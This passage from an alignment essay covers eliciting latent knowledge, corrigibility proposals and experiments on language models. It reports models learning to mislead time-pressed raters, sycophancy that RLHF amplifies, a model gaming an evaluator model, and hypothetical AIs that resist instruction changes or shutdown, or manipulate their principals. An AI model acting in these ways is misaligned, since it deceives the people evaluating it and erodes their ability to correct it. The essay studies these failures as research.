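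Deception is harder to classify. Christiano thinks it is relatively easy to tell from a description of a plan whether it would mislead somebody, at least compared with inventing such a plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that this only seems easy to humans, and Christiano disagreed. In the notation introduced earlier, H is misled about a question q when HumanAnswer(q, ω) differs from IntendedAnswer(q, ω). To check for this, A needs both the human simulator and the direct translator so that it can compare their answers.

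Christiano's claim is most convincing when A is considering a plan *because* it would mislead H, since A must then have worked out that H will believe something false. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that an AI would usually consider a plan because it looked good by the AI's own standards, and nothing would mark the plan as manipulative. For example, a search through thousands of plans for keeping a diamond on camera could turn up one that uses a fake diamond. A would then have to compare what H would believe with what A itself believes on every question that H might care about. A narrower rule that A must never assert what it believes to be false would require A to check only its own statements, but A could still mislead H by saying nothing.

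Avoiding manipulation requires the most translation. A can manipulate H with true statements, so it can't detect manipulation by checking whether H's beliefs are true. Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw the line between manipulation and good counsel, and Harms calls manipulation the hard part of corrigibility. Christiano's two main examples, the off button and lying, are both easier.

### Short-term preferences on reflection

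H would have answered differently about the new compound if H had known about the bees. Christiano can allow for this, because by "short-term preferences" he means what H would want A to do now if H had a long time to think about it. One of his readers illustrated the distinction with AlphaZero, a chess program. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its network suggests before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after searching through a huge number of continuations.

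In 2020, after Christiano had described inaccessible information, Wei Dai asked him whether these preferences on reflection might also be inaccessible. Christiano thought so, because they depend on how good H's situation actually is, which depends on things like which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating H or H's surroundings. Dai had earlier asked what would happen if H failed to realise that some resource, such as a reputation or a strategic location, was valuable. Christiano compared the danger to a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on easily measured numbers. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill, the quality of its code and its ability to hire.

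Christiano said this hadn't made him more pessimistic about alignment, and that he was trying to identify the hard cases. But he doubted that iterated amplification or debate alone could solve the problem at every level of capability, because some knowledge would never come up in the overseers' reasoning.

His answer to Dai implies a limit to what deference can do. If "what H wants" means H's reaction today, A can predict it easily but will spray the trees. If it means H's reaction on reflection, the bees are safe, but A needs to know what H would find out and how H would describe it. The off button works under either reading because H's first reaction and considered view about it nearly always agree.

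### Making deference the only goal

A commenter in the same discussion suggested that A could protect resources H hasn't noticed by trying to keep H able to achieve a wide range of goals, whichever H turns out to have. The commenter admitted that A can't observe this ability directly either, since A would have to judge how well H could pursue goals that H will never pursue. It would still be less inaccessible than H's true values.

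Harms's proposal for building corrigible AIs is similar in spirit. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. Harms had already set out the idea at length in *0. CAST* (2024), which argues against Christiano that training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences won't automatically make it corrigible.

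His reason is that few of those preferences are about corrigibility. Someone who asks a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee. If the robot can better satisfy preferences like that one by being a little less corrigible, it will. An AI in training is also likely to learn to seek signs of satisfaction, such as praise or a smile, and may calculate that it will lose some of these by refusing to shut down but gain more. Some people prefer flattery to the truth, and a commander on a battlefield may not want the AI to stop and consult anyone. In such cases, an AI that keeps people informed only because they like it would stop doing so.

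Harms thinks corrigibility has to be the AI's only goal because any other would give it a reason to resist correction. He expects corrigibility to be much simpler than human values and so easier to instill through training. His AI would respond to a request for coffee by confirming what kind, checking that the cup won't burn or upset anyone, and then fetching it. If its principal asked for a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. Harms regards misuse as probably the greatest flaw of the approach.

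Harms's AI isn't quite intent-aligned. If H sincerely wants never to hear about the household's details again, an AI that tries to do what H wants will stop mentioning them, while Harms's AI has a reason to keep H able to look into them and change course. Harms's AI needs to know less about what H wants, but it still needs to know what it means for H to be in control.

Harms tried to define this mathematically, and the attempt shows how hard it is to avoid referring to H's wants. Let v and w be two sets of wants, drawn independently from all those that people might have, and let v(x) be how well an outcome x satisfies v. Let f(w, r) be the outcome that the AI brings about when H really has wants w but makes a request that expresses wants r. In simplified form, H's power is the average value of

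v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))

The first term is how well things go, judged by v, when H's request expresses v. The second is how well they go, still judged by v, when the request expresses w. If the difference is large, what H asks for matters a lot, which sounds like a reasonable definition of power.

Suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee, and everyone values the right drink at 1, the wrong one at 0 and poison at −10. An AI that always serves what H asks for scores 1 on the first term and 0.5 on the second, so H's power is 0.5. A different AI serves poison if H asks for what H really wants, and otherwise serves what H asks for. Its first term averages 1 and −10, which is −4.5, and its second is always −10, so H's power is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5. The second AI therefore gives H more power by this measure, even though people usually ask for what they want and so nearly everyone gets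 poison.

Harms noticed this flaw in 2025 and added a note to *0. CAST* saying that the formalism had "failed catastrophically". He could drop the second term, but then an AI faced with an ambiguous request might gather power for itself until H made the request clearer. He still favours corrigibility as a target, without relying on the formula.

Harms has also become less confident about the basin of attraction. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible but work entirely differently inside, so the last step to full corrigibility might require building a new mind instead of adjusting the old one. Engineers who silence a worrying engine noise can drive the car to check whether they have fixed the fault, but no one can safely test a very powerful AI that way after removing every visible sign of incorrigibility. There had been essentially no experiments on Harms's proposal when Robert Wiblin interviewed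 him in October 2025. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, formerly of the same institute, doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on a sufficiently early attempt.

Even if Harms is right about the target, his AI still has to translate "my principal" and "in control". "In control" is harder to translate, because a principal may look and feel fully in control even when the AI has steered them into every decision.

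### Following instructions

The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in 2024 that developers would probably aim for an AI whose central goal is to follow its principal's instructions. It would learn what people mean by what they say, without having to work out what they want in any deeper sense. Herd calls this approach "do what I mean and check" and compares the AI to a good employee. Such an employee may be quite certain that the boss wants a holiday, but still asks before clearing the boss's diary. If told to open a European office, the employee brings back plans before committing the budget.

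"What I mean" still has to be translated, and Herd accepts that an AI would need a perfect understanding of H's values to get it exactly right every time. He thinks instructions leave more room for error than values do, because H can always add detail and the AI can always ask. In the aphid example, this works if H thinks to say, "Don't harm anything else in the orchard", or if the AI predicts the main effects of its plan and reports them before it starts. The report must be in H's terms, so this check also relies on an honest reporter.

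In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thinks that aligning an AI to follow instructions is harder than he had supposed, though more likely to be tried. One problem is that training rewards a model for carrying out the *last* instruction it received. If an AI is told to fetch coffee and cares about that above all, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its instructions before it gets back. Developers could make it care most about the *next* instruction instead, but then it has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it couldn't follow instructions while switched off. Herd's best remedy, which he says feels like a clumsy hack, is a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one.

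The AI must also know whose instructions to follow, including when the principal dies, when principals disagree, or when an impostor is convincing. Developers also train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd worries that an AI with a memory will reason about how these goals fit together and reach conclusions nobody can predict. He would prefer Harms's single target, but doubts that alignment researchers will have much say in the choice.

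### Concepts that only have to be close enough

If small mismatches are harmless, none of these proposals requires A's concepts to match H's exactly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that they often are harmless, in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He grants that an AI optimising the whole future for slightly wrong values may produce a future nearly worthless to people. But an AI that safely follows instructions uses its concepts differently, to check whether each action is dishonest or disobedient and reject it if so.

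Carlsmith compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but sometimes differs elsewhere. The second AI might still be honest whenever it matters, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. Likewise, recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs takes a less exact concept of a cat than designing the most catlike image possible. Even if the most honest and most schmonest actions are quite different, there is no particular reason why either should involve taking over the world.

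The filter has to withstand a search, though. If H tells A to make money over ten years without breaking the law, A will look hard for profitable plans that its idea of "breaking the law" doesn't rule out. If the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each bad plan, and A considers ten profitable bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a thousand such plans, it is above 99.99%. This problem is one reason Carlsmith wants people to restrict what AIs can do as well as what they are motivated to do. He also mentions that an AI might come to think about the world in new terms, to which its old concept of lying no longer properly applies. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, and thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations to restrain AIs much smarter than people.

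The human simulator is a kind of schmonesty, since it gives the same answers as an honest reporter throughout training, but its errors are systematic. If the SmartVault used it to reject plans that lose the diamond, it would stop every obvious theft but pass every theft that no human could detect, and a search for highly rated plans is likely to find the undetectable ones. Carlsmith's argument holds up better for rules about A's own conduct, such as not touching the camera or not copying itself to another machine, because people can often check these from a record of what A did. Enforcing a rule that H must not end up deceived, or without the diamond, still requires the direct translator.

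## What experiments on language models show

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about how likely training is to produce an AI that serves its operator's judgement, which the arguments so far leave open. They are relevant because developers train these models on people's ratings and researchers can examine the models' internal state. However, researchers need the right answers to score an experiment, so they mostly use questions that people can check, and a human simulator does well on those too. The most informative experiments are those in which researchers know the answers but withhold them from the raters or from the training.

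### Training on fallible judgements

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to score highly with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does when evaluators are short of time. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and another to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

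| Task | What training rewarded | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A reward model of general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Story questions | A reward model of ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

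Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. On the stories, the models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. In programming, the model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests while failing others. The researchers knew the right answers and the evaluators often missed them, so this looked like direct evidence that a model trained on evaluators' judgements learns to satisfy the evaluators, even with wrong answers.

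Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, traced much of the result to faults in the set-up. The reward model was never given the stories, and the model in training was given versions cut so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the whole story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three set-ups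 and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators have limited information too. This is a fair defence of the reward model, which stands in for H and may reasonably miss things, but it doesn't work as well for the model in training, which stands in for A. In the SmartVault example, A knows that the diamond is gone, whereas the model in this experiment usually could not know the answer and so could not choose between telling the truth and pleasing the evaluator.

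The corrected run therefore weakens the case that RLHF ordinarily teaches models to mislead, but it does not weaken the fourth premise of the argument for needing ELK, that a prediction of H's judgement fits the training evidence as well as the facts do. Once the reward model had access to the story, being right was a good way to score highly, just as the full backup was the best choice for both kinds of AI until the always-green page became available.

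There is better evidence on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's false belief earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Let g be the amount by which agreement earns more, and β the strength with which training pushes towards high rewards. Then

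odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βg)

If βg is 1, a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterward. If βg is 3, it will agree 95% of the time. For a model that knew better and agreed only 1% of the time, the rate rises to 2.7% if βg is 1 and 17% if βg is 3. When rewards vary among flattering answers and among corrections, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement under strong training, even if corrections receive higher rewards on average.

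In experiments on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that the difference in reward between agreeing and disagreeing answers shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They trace this difference to raters who prefer answers that agree with them. Friedl and colleagues' stronger theorem covers this case, in which evaluators make learnable mistakes during training and the best-scoring agent reproduces them. Shapira and colleagues knew which beliefs were false, so they could measure the effect, which supports the worry that flawed feedback favours what raters believe over what is true. The effect is weaker evidence about the fifth premise, which concerns what the AI is trying to do. A sycophantic model might resemble the flatterer, or it might wrongly think that users want agreement and stop once told otherwise,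 and the rate of agreement doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

An evaluator can also seem reliable early in training and fail later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator model answered "Yes" to questions about whether its solutions were good. The model's accuracy on reasoning problems improved greatly at first. With much longer training, it learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes", and its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

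The collapse did not occur when the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%. This remedy is similar to the one in the invented backup case, where H had to test about one backup in ten. The result suggests that a little reliable checking can help a lot, but someone must have the correct answers for that 1%, and the model must not be able to tell which problems are being checked.

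### Whether models keep truth apart from what someone says

A direct translator can work only if the model's internal state contains the truth in a form distinct from what the model says or what its evaluators believe. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test this. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, 96 copies in all. Each copy answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, but follows a wrong rule when the name is Bob. For addition, the model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

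The researchers then trained probes, simple formulas that predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. They fitted each probe to Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. The right answer and the model's answer are the same on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's, so a probe fitted to Alice's could learn to track either one. The experiment is therefore a small version of the choice between the two reporters.

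Most probes tracked the right answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this by the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to give Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on Alice's hard questions (0.87). It closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. A separate detector, trained only to recognise the model's normal internal state on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. Designers could use a similar detector as an alarm without needing to know the right answer.

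However, a language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and probes on the middle layers followed the truth more reliably than those on later layers, which sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Designers who picked a late layer because its probe did well on Alice's questions could unknowingly get a probe that followed Bob's answers.

These results weaken the suspicion that a direct translator must be much more complicated than a human simulator, since a weighted sum was often enough. But the conditions were favourable. The models already knew most of the answers before a light round of training taught them Bob's rule, people could check every question, and Bob is a character with a fixed quirk rather than a deceived observer. *MechELK* (2026), which locates relevant features inside a model and tests whether they affect its output, reports finding latent knowledge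 in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers can confirm such a figure only where they know the correct answers.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods under less favourable conditions. The methods used labels only for easier questions, or no labels at all, which is all designers would have if people could not judge the hard questions. In one test, a model had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The character's opinion was apparently more prominent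 in the model than these features, and sometimes more prominent than which solution was correct.

In another test, the researchers used statements from a fact-checking site whose political leaning was unrelated to whether they were true. When asked to identify the true statements, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political leaning better than the facts. This supports the fourth premise in a slightly different form, because a method for finding "the truth" can instead track a rival property that nobody had in mind. The researchers could see the mistake because they had correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such labels, a method could fail unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

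In their last test, they mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, and looked for methods that were confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. None did this well. Even methods that ranked the maths solutions accurately were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. A probe for "what H would want on reflection" might similarly give a confident answer when the question has no definite answer.

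Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected when a model was writing flawed code that researchers had deliberately trained it to write. On their own models, the probe did no better than chance at detecting errors that the models had learned to make convincing. This could mean that deception researchers didn't intend leaves weaker traces. But if a model isn't shown enough of a story to answer a question about it, there is no hidden knowledge for a probe to find, so the result is weak evidence about ELK.

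### Reporters for language models

Each probe answers only one question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained something much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model that takes in activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal state, and a question in ordinary English, and answers in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and tasks where the oracle had to predict the text before or after the activations.

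They then tried the oracles on models with secrets that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had built for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One of these models writes replies that suit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. Another gives hints about a secret word without saying it. In the terms used earlier, these models are moved by a fact but don't report it. For the secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For a model that follows coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. Much simpler methods can work too. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results by giving the model the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and letting it finish the message. The oracles did at least as well as the best of these simpler methods on two of the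 three kinds of secret.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with judging these successes. An oracle may use the activations only to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text as any reader could. Such an oracle is a human simulator, and on most questions about a text it gives the same answers as an oracle that reads the model's own conclusions.

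One of the tests in *Activation Oracles* rules this out. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the favourite food, sport and other details of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, so nobody could work out the favourite food from the text. With full training, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without it, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles read some information that is only in the model, though not much. Karvonen and colleagues add that the oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little information.

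This means that a reporter trained on easy questions can sometimes reveal what a model denies. That is some evidence against the sixth premise, if the premise requires a complete solution to ELK. The result does not show how the oracle would answer questions that its trainers would have gotten wrong. People already knew the answers to the true-or-false questions in its training, so both reporters would have scored the same on them.

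### Asking for a better evaluator than the one in training

The approaches above look for the truth inside the model without changing the training feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) change how the model learns from that feedback. They attach to each training example a description of the evaluator who will reward it, including the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator to the model and hope it will behave accordingly. They present this as a way to get the direct translator instead of the human simulator.

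In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The evaluator's suggestibility, s, is between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. When the user's sum is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. When the sum is right, agreeing earns at least 1 and disagreeing earns nothing. If all values of s are equally common, their average is 1, so a model that isn't told s earns as much on average from agreeing with a wrong sum as from rejecting it. A model that is told s earns most by rejecting wrong sums when s is below 1 and agreeing with them when s is above 1.

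Harris and colleagues then told the model that the evaluator's suggestibility was zero, a value it had never seen. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions and 48.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs and stayed about as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

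This is weak evidence against the view that only a solution to ELK could make a model use the better target. In about half of the training range, correcting the user was already rewarded more than agreeing, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. The SmartVault's owner has no evaluators who can catch the best thieves and so start such a pattern. The Alignment Research Center's objection to learning from a series of better and better evaluators also applies, because the model may have learned to imitate a slightly better evaluator. One-digit addition can't rule this out, since anyone who isn't suggestible gets the sums right.

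The other experiment comes closer to a case where every evaluator has a fault. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political writing labelled by its slant, which was strong or moderate and either progressive or conservative. They then asked for "UNBIASED" writing, a label the model had not seen in training. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the model was trained without labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The labels undid part of the harm caused by the slanted training, since the original model scored 82.0% on the same request, though it refused to answer more often.

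Here, too, the training examples fall on both sides of the target, because an unbiased article lies somewhere between a progressive one and a conservative one. H's mistakes about a hidden theft all go in the same direction, so the right answer doesn't lie between them. Even-handedness also can't be checked the way a sum can, and the grading came from a model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles. Harris and colleagues treat the size of the gain with caution because the two models are related.

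A harder test would use questions that the evaluators get wrong but whose answers the researchers know. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes such a task, on which language models do much better than people. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples, and only 60% of their labels were right. If researchers trained a reporter on those labels and told it how they were wrong, its answers could show whether it had learned to correct the annotators or to imitate them.

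### How well models predict wants and verdicts

An assistant that already models H can easily become a human simulator, but only if it predicts H's verdicts well. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained language models of three sizes to play the user, using about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the reply followed the instructions. Nobody had recorded what the real users thought, so the researchers had a larger model infer these evaluations.

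The simulators' ratings of 909 other conversations about mathematics and document writing had a rank correlation of between 0.38 and 0.40 with the ratings real users had given. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Models of the same sizes without this training, when asked to play the user, scored between 0.24 and 0.34. The largest trained simulator did no better than the smallest. Because the ratings they were compared with came from real users, these figures are a fair measure of how well the simulators predict users' verdicts, and they suggest that small models are still rough human simulators.

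They are still human simulators by design, because Naous and colleagues restrict the private thoughts to things a user could observe, such as whether a reply has the right format, and exclude judgements that users lack the knowledge to make. They then used the smallest simulator's ratings as the reward for training a small assistant. The share of requirements that the assistant met on a separate checklist rose from 28.8% to 41.4%, about the same as when a separate judge model supplied the reward. So in ordinary work, an AI that aims at predicted approval can get better at doing what people ask, which fits the earlier claim that judgement is a good guide among honest attempts. The checklist covered only the content of the assistant's replies, so it could not have detected faults that didn't show in them.

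A predictor of verdicts may also be consistently biased. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists and an automatic rater scored the same transcripts of interviews with people playing patients. They compared a model trained on simulated patients with the original model in each of 60 scenarios. The trained model scored higher in 46 scenarios according to the psychiatrists and in 55 according to the automatic rater. The correlation between their scores for the trained model was about 0.58. If developers used such a rater's scores as the reward, the AI could learn to produce whatever the rater scores highly instead of what H wants or what H would say.

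Predicting what someone wants without hearing from them can be even harder. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a person who happens to prefer poems that mention the sun. The paper's method, which looks for a set of labels that make sense together to the model, did no better than chance at predicting which of two poems this person would prefer. Nothing in the task hinted at the sun, so even a reporter that read the model's internal state perfectly would not have found the preference there. Missing information of this kind is easy to confuse with knowledge that the model has but doesn't report.

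*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) finds a similar gap in less artificial cases. It compares flawed replies that a model could repair by itself with ones it could repair only after user feedback. When the same model judged which of two replies was better, it was 15.5 percentage points less accurate in the second group. The researchers selected cases where they knew which reply had fixed the flaw, so they could check the model's judgments. This supports treating finding out what H wants, where asking H helps most, as a separate task from judging outcomes.

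Users often supply the missing information unprompted. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis in which users corrected or interrupted AI assistants 44% of the time. But in the ChatGPT conversations, users criticised only about 14% of replies and praised about 1%. Some users who say nothing about a reply are content, some have noticed a fault and rephrased their request, and some have not noticed that anything is wrong. An assistant could tell the first two groups apart by asking, but users in the third group would also say they were content.
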